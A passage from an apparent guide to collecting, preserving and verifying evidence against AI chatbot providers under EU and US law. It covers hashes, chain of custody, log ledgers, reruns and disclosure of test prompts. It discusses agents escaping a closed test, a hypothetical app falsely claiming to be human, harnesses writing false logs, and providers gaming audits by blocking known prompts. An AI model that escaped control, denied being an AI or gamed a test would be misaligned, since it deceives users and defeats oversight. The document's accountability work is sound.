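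The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a closed test fits this definition poorly. The Commission's argument from Article 55 seems stronger.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied, but the Commission's powers to enforce them only began on 2 August. The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for anything they did or failed to do before then.

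Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Whether a break-in at a software company qualifies depends on the damage, so the victims' records can also help show whether the provider had to report it.

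The Court of Justice would ultimately decide what the exclusion for testing before release means, but the companies' records can answer the factual questions it raises. Release records would show whether each model was already on the market when its agents escaped. If it was, the company would find the exclusion much harder to invoke. Dated drafts of the risk assessments would show whether the company had considered the danger of an escape before one happened or only wrote about it afterwards.

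## Preserving outputs so that others can rely on them

Suppose the companion app told an investigator in Lisbon on 3 October that it was human. A year later, the company's expert asks how the authority knows that the app wrote those words on that day in answer to that question. By then the company may have replaced the system and lawfully deleted its own copy of the conversation. The authority's answer will depend on what the investigator saved that afternoon and who has handled the files since.

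### Digital forensics without a device

Investigators of ordinary computer crime can follow ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012 that divides the early handling of digital evidence into four steps. *Identification* is finding and documenting whatever may hold evidence, such as a laptop. *Collection* is taking the laptop away. *Acquisition* is copying its data, and *preservation* is protecting the laptop and the copy from change. If a company doubts the copy, its own expert can copy the same disk again and compare the two copies.

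An investigator can't take a chatbot away, so the collection step doesn't apply. The investigator still has to identify which product, app version and type of account to test. Acquisition changes most, because the denial didn't exist until the investigator asked the question, and asking again may produce a different answer. The closest case in the standard is the memory of a running computer, which changes while the examiner copies it. Nobody can repeat that copying exactly, so the examiner has to use a reliable method and document every step. An authority can treat a chatbot's answer the same way. Once the answer is in a file, preservation works as it does for any other file.

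The UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley first published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* in 2020, for people who collect online evidence of human rights abuses. It advises them to save a page's address and source code, an image of the full page, and any embedded files with their metadata. It also advises them to record who collected the material, when, and from which network address, and to compute a hash. These steps suit the images that Grok posted on X, because each had a public address until X removed the image. They suit a private chat less well, because the conversation's address normally opens only for the account that held it, and the Protocol mostly assumes that investigators are looking at what other people posted. The Lisbon investigator wrote half of the conversation, so the authority has to document the investigator's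 conduct as carefully as the app's.

### The record of one test call

The table gives an invented record for the denial of 3 October.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Exact text of all 14 messages, including edits and retries | The question was sincere |
| Place in the test | Conversation 412 of a planned 1,000 | The authority hasn't hidden failed attempts |
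| Account | Test account 6, free plan, opened 21 September, memory off | Earlier chats didn't cause the denial |
| Location | Lisbon, Portuguese network address | The service was open to people in the EU |
| Interface | Android app, version 4.12 | The answer came from the consumer product |
| Model requested | App offers no choice | The tester didn't pick an unusual model |
| Model served | "companion-0926", from network traffic | Which version the provider's server named |
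| Settings | Portuguese, standard character; temperature and hidden instructions not visible | The conditions for repeating the test |
| Time | Question at 14:07:31, reply complete at 14:07:36 (UTC) | The date of the breach |
| Raw response | File of the data received, plus a screen recording | The exact words |
| Tester | Names of the investigator and of a colleague who watched | Who can testify |
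| Hash | A code for each file | Nobody has changed the files since |
| Independent timestamp | 14:09:02 UTC, from an outside service | The files existed by then |

When the investigator can't see a value, such as the temperature, it is better to write "not visible" than to leave a blank, which could also mean that nobody looked. A field that seems unimportant can matter later, as the name of the served model did in Facchini's audit.

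The raw response can differ from what stays on the screen. Some chat services display an answer as the model writes it, then replace it with an apology if a filter flags it. A screenshot taken at the end would show only the apology, even though the user had time to read the original answer.

The recorded time should include its time zone, and someone should check the device's clock. The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December. An image received at 23:30 UTC on 1 December would have arrived on 2 December in Brussels but on 1 December in Lisbon, and the company would raise this.

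Only the company can supply the rest of the record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what happened, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was in use at the time, which prompt templates and settings it had, and which customers were using it. The bank also needs to know who approved the release and whether anyone made emergency changes. In many companies this information is scattered across software tools, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes that companies keep it in one chronological record that links each technical change to the person who authorised it. An authority could then use the time and account in its own record to find the matching entry in the company's.

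### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, a widely used hash method, turns the word "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as an existing one. So if the investigator computes a file's code on 3 October and the company's expert gets the same code a year later, the file hasn't changed.

That assumes nobody has replaced the stored code along with the file. A *hash chain* makes such a replacement harder to hide, because the software computes each code from the new record and the previous code together:

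code of a record = hash(record + code of the previous record)

In a toy version, the records are the numbers 12, 30 and 45. The rule for each record's code is to multiply the previous code by 7, add the record and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, the codes are 12, 14 and 43. If somebody later changes the second record from 30 to 31, its code becomes 15 and the final code becomes 50. Anyone who wrote down the 43 can tell that an earlier record has changed.

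A person who controls the whole chain can still change a record and recompute every code after it, so the authority should give the latest code to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. The service receives the code but not the conversation, adds the time, and signs the code and time together. An authority that runs a hundred conversations a day can protect all of them by having the service stamp the last code each evening.

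None of this shows that a record was true when it entered the chain. If the investigator had typed an invented denial into the first record, every later code would still match. In the toy example, a false 12 leads to 14 and 43 just as a true 12 would. The timestamping service also signs whatever code it receives. In the record above, the investigator had the files for nearly a minute and a half before the service stamped them. No code can show what happened to the files in that time.

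### Ways to capture the answer

Screenshots are the easiest way to save a denial, but they are also the easiest to fake. Anyone can change the words on a web page with the browser's built-in tools and then take an unedited screenshot of the altered page. Screenshots also tend to leave out the beginning of a long conversation. People still bring them to court, as in a Dutch case about Grok.

A screen recording shows the question being entered and the answer appearing. The investigator can start recording before opening the app and finish by opening the same conversation on a second device. If the answer appears there too, it almost certainly came from the company's server. A shared link, like the one noyb used to identify Holmen's conversation with ChatGPT, allows a similar check as long as the company keeps the page online.

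The investigator can also save the network traffic, meaning the data that the app or browser exchanged with the server. It often contains details that the screen doesn't show, such as a conversation identifier or the name of the model. Encryption protects this data from outsiders in transit, but it doesn't prove to a court who wrote it. Both ends of the connection have the same secret keys, so an investigator could use them to forge a convincing reply from the server. Tools such as TLSNotary reduce this problem by involving a third party in the connection, so that the investigator can't forge a reply alone. Traffic files can also contain passwords or login codes. The authority should remove these from the copy it gives the company, and keep the original with its own hash.

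A *digital signature* from the provider would be the best evidence of who sent an answer. The provider computes the signature with a key that only it has, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A provider that had signed the denial would struggle to accuse the investigator of inventing it. The signature still wouldn't show which model wrote the words, because a provider can sign any text. Consumer chatbots don't normally sign their answers. Some image generators attach signed information about an image's origin, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

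For the companion app, an authority should combine a screen recording with a capture of the network traffic. To fake the denial, someone would have to make the timestamps in the two records match to the second, and make both match the conversation still stored in the account.

### Who has handled the files

After the test, the Lisbon investigator might copy the files to a memory stick and hand it to a technician, who uploads them to the authority's evidence store. The *chain of custody* is the documented history of these steps. At each handover, both people sign, note the time and reason, and compute the hash again. The authority locks one copy away and works only on another. If the hash of the working copy no longer matches in March, staff can use the history to find when it changed, and return to the locked copy.

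Grades, translations and other later work need to be kept in separate files from the original conversation. If a grader's verdict is added to the conversation file, the file's hash changes, and the company can ask what else in the file was changed. A translation from Portuguese also needs its own file because it is a new document with its own author, whom the company may want to question.

### Records with a single writer

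Outsiders usually can't check what a company's software wrote in its logs, which is the same problem as with the first record in a hash chain. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents that write computer code. The program that runs such an agent, called its *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record of what happened.

In all sixteen agent frameworks examined, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that the harness could only add to, but the harness still wrote the entries.

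To test what a seal on such a record proves, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and had the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified on all 28, as it should have, since nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or a similar kind happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

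Reading a record carefully did not make up for having no second record to compare it with. Researchers took 115 records, changed one thing in a copy of each, then showed records one at a time to three language models and 20 people and asked whether each had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
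| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude performed best, but it detected only about half of the alterations. Gemini detected more but wrongly flagged two in five of the unaltered records, which would make its findings unreliable as evidence. Large changes were no easier for Claude to detect than small ones. When the models cited passages to explain what had gone wrong in a run, they also greatly overstated how often something other than the agent's own words supported their evidence.

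Dai and colleagues got far better results by comparing the harness's record with an outside *ledger*. To build the ledger, they placed a separate program between the harness and the model to log every message, and also logged every process and file change on the computer. A mechanical comparison then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two. In their cleanest test, where they fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, it caught 64 of 66 alterations.

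In the same test, the check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The check for missing entries flagged 15 of them, but these were real omissions by SWE-agent. With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, or somewhat higher because the runs shared 14 tasks. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions named in advance. Adding exceptions after reading those records reduced the 37 to one. An authority should therefore set its own rules of comparison before it sees a company's logs.

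The method has other weaknesses. When the researchers gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the check would miss, it succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, each time by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter rule stopped this but flagged two of 21 honest records from one harness. The ledger also can't show the content of an agent's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, on five harnesses. The finding about the sixteen frameworks comes from language models that read the source code. Two models agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and differed slightly on the other, but no person checked that part of the audit.

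The comparison also works only if the ledger is accurate. If the authority's copy of a chat contains a denial and the company's log doesn't, one of them is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. A third copy can help identify the faulty record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own stored copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their ledger exactly. If the company behind the companion app rents its model, the provider may have a copy of the same exchange and less reason to protect the app.

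### When the authority is the only writer

During an evaluation under the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that could track the tests, which leaves the Commission as the only party recording them. The Commission can hash and timestamp every file, but the company can still argue that this doesn't prove the files are accurate, because 28 false records also had valid seals.

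A court will give some weight to the word of officials, as the General Court did with the inspectors in the E.ON case. But in an automated test of 10,000 calls, no person witnesses most of the answers. A fault in the Commission's own test program could drop replies, as SWE-agent did, without anyone acting dishonestly.

The Commission could reduce the problem by having an outside expert, who had no part in writing the tests, run a program that logs all traffic between the Commission's computers and the provider's. The expert's log would be a second record.

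The provider could also keep an encrypted log while a neutral party holds the key. The provider couldn't read the test questions during the evaluation, and the neutral party could open the log if a dispute arose. Alternatively, the provider's server could send an outsider a hash of each answer. The server would have to add a random number to each answer before hashing it, and keep that number for later checking. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could guess a short answer such as "Yes, I'm an AI", hash the guess and compare the results.

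Even just a count of requests would help. If the provider's server counted 10,000 requests and the Commission's file contained 9,200, the provider could ask what happened to the other 800. The provider couldn't learn the Commission's questions from a count, so the Commission would have little reason to switch it off.

### Authentication in American courts

Rule 901 sets a low threshold for authenticity, which is easy to meet with testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) lists such testimony as the first example of how to authenticate an item. The Lisbon investigator could testify to seeing the app write the denial. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can instead describe the process that produced the item and show that the process gives accurate results.

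Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace the witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. For copies, the certificate usually states that the copy's hash matches the original's. U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explains in its committee notes that a certificate for a spreadsheet shows only that the spreadsheet came from the computer, and "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". If someone certifies a web page containing a defamatory statement, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there.

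For the companion app, a certificate under Rule 902(14) could show that the file in court is identical to the one on the investigator's laptop. The authority would still need the investigator, the network traffic or the company's log to link the laptop's file to the app.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay published online by the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under that rule. The courts treated the evidence as admissible, or potentially admissible, in twelve of them. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two, and thirteen of the opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the evidence. American judges don't always distinguish authenticity from reliability. In one of the cases, a New York court refused to admit in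 advance spreadsheets of encrypted messages, because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. An authority that offers a spreadsheet of 1,000 chatbot replies could meet the same objection, so it should be ready to produce the raw files.

### The proposed rules on AI evidence

A proposed Rule 707 would require some AI-generated evidence to pass a reliability test. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The revised version applies when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, normally by calling an expert to explain the system. The *Report of the Advisory Committee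 on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) adds that in exceptional cases other proof might be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

The rule probably wouldn't apply to the companion app's denial, because the authority offers the denial to prove that the app wrote it, not as an expert opinion. The rule is more likely to apply to a language model's verdicts on 10,000 conversations, because a human expert who classified the same conversations would be giving expert testimony. Under the draft note, a court would ask whether anyone had validated the grader in similar circumstances, which records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. An authority that had measured its grader's accuracy on the app's own answers could answer most of these questions.

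Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026, the committee postponed publishing the revised version so it could hear from technical experts first. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2029. That date may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

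The committee has also drafted, but not approved, a Rule 901(c) for claims that AI fabricated evidence. Under the draft, a company that called the authority's recording an AI fake would first have to produce evidence that could support that finding. The authority would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic, and a witness's testimony alone would not ordinarily be enough.

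The committee discussed the subject in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that a policy lawyer from OpenAI told the meeting she didn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI-generated images in the future. The committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. If an authority had only a cropped screenshot of the denial, the company might be able to cite several of these.

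Disputes over whether evidence is a deepfake still seem to be rare in federal courts. Brinsa describes a survey of 931 federal judges from early 2026, in which only 15 reported that a party had made such an objection to an image or recording.

### The European Union's courts

The EU's courts have no equivalent of Rules 901 and 902. They evaluate evidence freely and judge a document's credibility by its origin, its author, the circumstances in which it was drawn up, and whether its content seems sound. An EU judge would therefore be more likely to treat the objections to a transcript as arguments about its weight than as reasons to exclude it.

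Under Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU law on electronic signatures and similar services, courts presume that a *qualified* timestamp shows the correct time and that the data hasn't changed since. Only services that meet the regulation's requirements and have been approved by a national authority can issue one. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but an authority relying on one may have to prove that the service that issued it was reliable.

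If the Lisbon investigator had used a qualified service, the company would have to disprove the time of 14:09:02 or show that someone had changed the files afterwards. The presumption doesn't cover the 86 seconds between the app's reply and the stamp, so for that period the authority would rely on the screen recording and the colleague who watched.

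## Repeating the test and letting the company check it

Suppose the authority has recorded 1,000 conversations with the companion app, found denials in 12 of them, and sent its findings to the company. The company's expert can check the findings in several ways, which answer different questions.

| Check | What the expert needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating from the stored answers | The authority's files | Whether the authority graded and counted correctly |
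| Rerunning the test on the same version | A working copy of the whole deployed system | Whether that version breaks the rule about as often as the authority reported |
| Rerunning the test on the current version | An ordinary account | Whether the problem continues |

### Recalculating from the stored answers

The expert can regrade the 1,000 conversations, recompute the violation rate and look for missing conversations. The model's randomness doesn't affect these checks because the answers are already in the file. Finding the same 12 denials would confirm the authority's grading and arithmetic, but not that the app wrote the answers.

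Recalculating a result often exposes choices that nobody wrote down. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight language models to list the rules and conditions in written prompts, and repeated each request up to five times to see whether the list stayed the same. Sarkar had tested some prompts in more than one round and had to decide which round to count. All the runs agreed for 27.6% of the combinations of prompt and model when the round with the larger budget took priority, and for 20.5% when the earliest round did. Both rules are reasonable, and the choice between them changed the figures for four of the eight models. An authority that sent some of its questions in both September and October would face the same choice.

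Sarkar found such problems without running a new test, because 293 raw answers still existed. It was harder to resolve an error in an earlier version of the study, which had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu couldn't be reached. The test program gave up after 60 seconds, which is too short for some models that reason at length. By the time Sarkar noticed this, the service hosting the models had retired them, so Sarkar couldn't establish the cause and withdrew the finding.

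### Rerunning the test on the same version

An expert who reruns the test on the same version should get a similar rate, though the denials may not occur in the same 12 conversations. If the expert got only four denials in 1,000 conversations, the company would have weak grounds for saying it had refuted the authority, because two tests of the same system would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. If the expert got none, the two sides would have to find out what differed between their tests, because chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 2,000 times.

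The expert needs every part of the system that could have affected the answers. If the companion app's company rents its model, different companies hold different parts.

| Part | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model's supplier |
| Hidden instructions | The app company |
| Filters | Either company, or both |
| Settings, including temperature and routing rules | Both companies |
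| Tools, and what they returned at the time | The app company |
| Serving software and details of the chips | Whoever runs the servers |

Saving the weights alone isn't enough to repeat a test. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated parts of a model's training to check a company's account of it. Besides the weights, they had to save the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data, among other things. They could then repeat 2,100 training steps exactly. If an app searches the web, someone also has to save the pages it received, because the same search may return different pages a year later.

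The expert may have little time to repeat the test before the model is withdrawn. Sarkar finished the main measurements in June 2026, and the host withdrew four of the eight models on 15 July. By 17 August, ten of the 15 models named anywhere in the study were gone. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. When a model had a retirement date, it was on average about 18 months after publication, and a contested legal case can easily take longer than that.

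Missing files can prevent a rerun even while the model is available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to have published everything necessary. Only five were complete enough to run. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of those five, though two seemed partly reproducible. An authority should therefore ask someone outside its team to rerun the test from the files alone while the model version is still in service.

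### What providers keep

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model should therefore still be available for an official test. The promise doesn't mention filters, hidden instructions or serving software, so Anthropic could keep the promise and still be unable to rebuild the system the public used.

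OpenAI's documentation states that a model no longer accepts requests "through the standard API" after its shutdown date. This wording leaves open whether OpenAI keeps or deletes the weights, so an authority would have to ask. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can save a copy, but the app company's instructions to the model and its filters may still be secret.

Storing a version costs much less than keeping it in service. Anthropic describes preserving weights as a "small and low-cost first step", while the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to how many there are. An authority that asks a company to store a version and start it up only for a test is therefore asking for fairly little.

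### Orders to preserve a version

In January 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep its documents and data about Grok before it had opened an investigation into the chatbot, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The legal basis was the Digital Services Act, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot*. That Act lets the Commission supervise very large online platforms, so it wouldn't help against a small companion app. "Documents and data" should cover hidden instructions and a filter's code, but it is less clear that X had to keep each old version of Grok in runnable form.

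The American order to preserve ChatGPT's logs covered the outputs, but not the model versions that generated them. Judge Stein upheld the order in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that on 9 October Judge Wang ended the duty to keep new logs, with some exceptions. American companies also have a general duty to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. An authority can remove doubt about when that duty began by sending the company a letter listing the parts of the system it wants kept.

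Under its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a general-purpose model off the market. The regulation doesn't mention preserving old versions of a model. A provider that deleted an old version after receiving a demand for access to it would probably risk a fine for refusing access, but might not if it had deleted the version a week before the demand.

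The authority should also ask the company to compute a hash of every preserved file immediately and give the hashes to an outsider. Otherwise the company could hand over a better-behaved version a year later. Xia and colleagues' system applies the same principle by making the company seal its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check. A hash can't show that the preserved version is the one the public used, so the authority still has to compare that version's behavior with the answers recorded at the time.

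### When a repair matters

Testing the current version shows what the public gets now. If the app still denies being an AI, the authority has good grounds to ask a court to order the company to stop. If the denials have ended, a court has less reason to make that order, unless it thinks they are likely to start again.

A repair doesn't undo the false answers people already received, although it may reduce a fine. Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, if the conduct was continuing or repeated, the five-year limitation period for a fine starts only when the conduct stops. If a provider broke the rules from October 2026 until it repaired its model on 20 January 2027, the Commission could fine it until January 2032. Steps in the investigation can restart the period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

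The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It could do so if a company ended a case by saying it had fixed the problem generally when it had only blocked the authority's own prompts.

In American federal courts, Rule 407 generally stops the other side from using a repair to prove that the company was at fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. The other side can still use the repair for some other purposes, such as showing that it was possible if the company denies this.

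### What a company can do with the prompts

The company has good reasons to ask for the authority's prompts. It can't argue that a question was insincere or contrived without reading it, and its engineers need examples to find the fault. But they could also block the 12 prompts that produced denials and change nothing else. Rerunning the same 1,000 prompts would then produce no denials, while users who worded their questions differently would get as many as before.

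Meta did something similar in Japan, according to a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements to see how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to internal documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the searches returned no fraudulent ads for four days in a row, and a Japanese legislator praised the improvement.

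Meta's spokesperson said this was not misleading because the company also removed the ads from its platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the regulators had treated their searches as a sample of all the advertising. Once Meta was removing scams from those particular searches, the results no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how little a company has to change if it knows the test. They considered tools that give a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview, and a rule that limits the gap between two groups' success rates. The number of answers that a cheating provider has to change is at least:

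changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the test

Suppose the test has 400 applicants, 200 from each group, and the gap is one percentage point above the limit. The provider has to change only two answers (0.01 × 200) to bring the gap down to the limit.

### Ways to disclose the prompts

The authority should finish its test, then hash and timestamp the files before showing the company the prompts. Sharing them at that point can't weaken the evidence of the past breach. It can only spoil later tests that use the same prompts.

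For those tests, the authority needs the held-back set of new prompts from the same source. If the real denial rate were still 1.2%, a held-back set of 300 prompts would produce at least one denial about 97% of the time. The authority should give an outsider a hash of this set before it discloses the first set, so that it can later prove it didn't write harder questions after seeing the repair. It should also send the prompts from ordinary accounts. The authority can use each set only once, because the company may keep the conversations and work out which ones came from the authority. If the authority relies on the results as evidence, it will have to let the company check those prompts too.

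A neutral expert can read all the prompts and answers, rerun the test and report whether the findings hold, without telling the company which words to block. The company gets an independent check, but its engineers learn less about the fault. The company may also distrust an expert the authority chose.

In a joint test, the two sides agree on the prompts, the grading criteria and the number of conversations, and both record every answer, so neither can easily dispute the record afterwards. But the company can prepare the system for the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. This matters much less if the test uses a preserved version whose hashes an outsider has held since the investigation began, because the company can't alter those files without changing the hashes. Joint tests are therefore well suited to disputes about what an old version did, while unannounced tests from ordinary accounts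 are better evidence about the current version.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way for an auditor to test a system with the provider's cooperation but without revealing the test. The provider answers many more questions than the test contains and commits to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method called *private information retrieval* to fetch only the answers it wants, without the provider learning which ones. To be confident of passing, a cheating provider has to change many more answers than it would if it knew the test.

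The more answers the provider changes, the easier it is to catch. Suppose the auditor already knows the tool's true answers to 20 of its 400 questions, from earlier use of the public service, and the provider can't recognise those questions. If the provider changed two answers, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of finding a changed one among the 20. If it had to change 40, the chance would be 88%. The calculation works best for a tool that always gives the same answer to the same question. With the companion app, a different answer could be due to chance.

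### The provider's rights in a Commission case

Articles 7 to 9 of the implementing regulation set out how a provider of a general-purpose model can defend itself before the Commission fines it. After receiving the Commission's preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so the provider can attach its own test results. It can also request an extension, with reasons, before the deadline passes.

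Three weeks should be enough to regrade stored answers or to run 10,000 prompts on the company's own servers. It may be too short to rebuild a version the company withdrew a year earlier, so the company has its own reason to preserve old versions.

The provider can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It can then get every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. Under Article 8, a limited number of outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted. The provider engages them and names them to the Commission in advance. They can't be its employees, and they can't tell it what the documents contain. If they think the provider itself needs to see more, they have one week to ask. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases, when this access is indispensable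 to the provider's right to be heard.

Even from the outside experts, the Commission can in exceptional cases withhold or partly black out a document, if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its importance for the defence. The right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents at all. Article 9 lets the Commission require suppliers of documents to identify and justify each claim of secrecy. If a supplier doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission must give at least a week's notice before disclosing something against the supplier's wishes.

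The regulation doesn't mention test prompts, so the Commission will have to fit them into these categories. The company would normally see any prompts the Commission quotes in its findings. If the Commission blacked them out as confidential, the company's outside experts could still read them, check the grading and, if they had access to the model, repeat the test. The company might then learn that the finding was sound without learning which questions to block. But it could object that it can't explain a failure its own engineers aren't allowed to see. That objection would be strong if a large fine depended on those prompts, but much weaker if the Commission kept them secret only to check whether a later fix worked.

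### When two inspectors disagree

Two official bodies can examine the same fixed documents and reach very different results. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools and makes employers publish the results. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces this law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt also give the figure of 17 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and add that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence,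 the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

Several of the 17 problems could be at the same company, so the count doesn't show how often the two bodies disagreed. If each problem was at a different company, and the city's one case was among them, the two bodies gave the same verdict on only 16 of the 32 companies. The kappa would be about 0.06, hardly better than chance. If all 17 problems were at just five companies, again including the city's one case, the two bodies agreed on 28 of the 32.

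Randomness in the hiring tools can't explain the difference, because both bodies were reading published reports. DLA Piper points to the city's procedures. City staff hadn't used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but, according to Timko and Schmidt, declined to investigate all the potential violations fully. It is therefore still unclear how many of the 17 were real breaches.

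If one inspector accused a company and another cleared it, the company would certainly raise the disagreement in court. An authority can reduce this risk by having its inspectors judge each case before discussing it and recording how often they disagree.

Agreement doesn't prove that either inspector is right. In Sarkar's study, a large Mistral model repeated its own answers slightly more consistently than a much smaller one, but it found only 84% of the rules marked in the prompts, while the smaller model found 94%. Two inspectors trained on the same faulty checklist could likewise agree on every conversation and make the same mistakes. The authority can check for shared mistakes by including some conversations that a lawyer outside the team has already classified.

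## When a demonstrated failure obliges the company to answer

Suppose the authority has recorded 12 denials by the companion app, and the company's expert has checked the files and found no mistake. The company might say that a filter broke down that week, say that anyone could have faked the recordings, or stay silent. The rules on the burden of proof determine how much the company must show for either answer to count, and what a court may conclude from its silence.

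### How the task of answering passes to the company

The *legal burden* is the burden of proof in the strict sense, and in most cases it stays with the authority throughout. The *evidential burden* is the need to produce evidence on a particular point or risk losing on that point, and it can pass back and forth. Once the authority produces a well-recorded denial, a court will probably accept that the denial happened unless the company responds. If the company produces a server log that doesn't contain the denial, the authority has to explain the log, perhaps by showing that the logging program drops messages.

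The EU's Court of Justice applies this reasoning even to fines. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, it held that one side's evidence may call for an explanation from the other, and that a court may treat the point as proved if none comes. The Court went further in the E.ON case, where the company had suggested that the seal might have given a false result because it was past its shelf life. It held that when the Commission's evidence is sufficient in principle, the company must prove, not merely suggest, that such a circumstance existed and that it undermines the evidence.

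On that reasoning, the companion app's company couldn't answer a properly recorded denial just by saying that recordings can be faked. But the Court made an exception for cases where the Commission's conduct has made it impossible for a company to prove its case. A model provider might use this exception if the Commission had ordered it to switch off the logs that could have contradicted the Commission's record.

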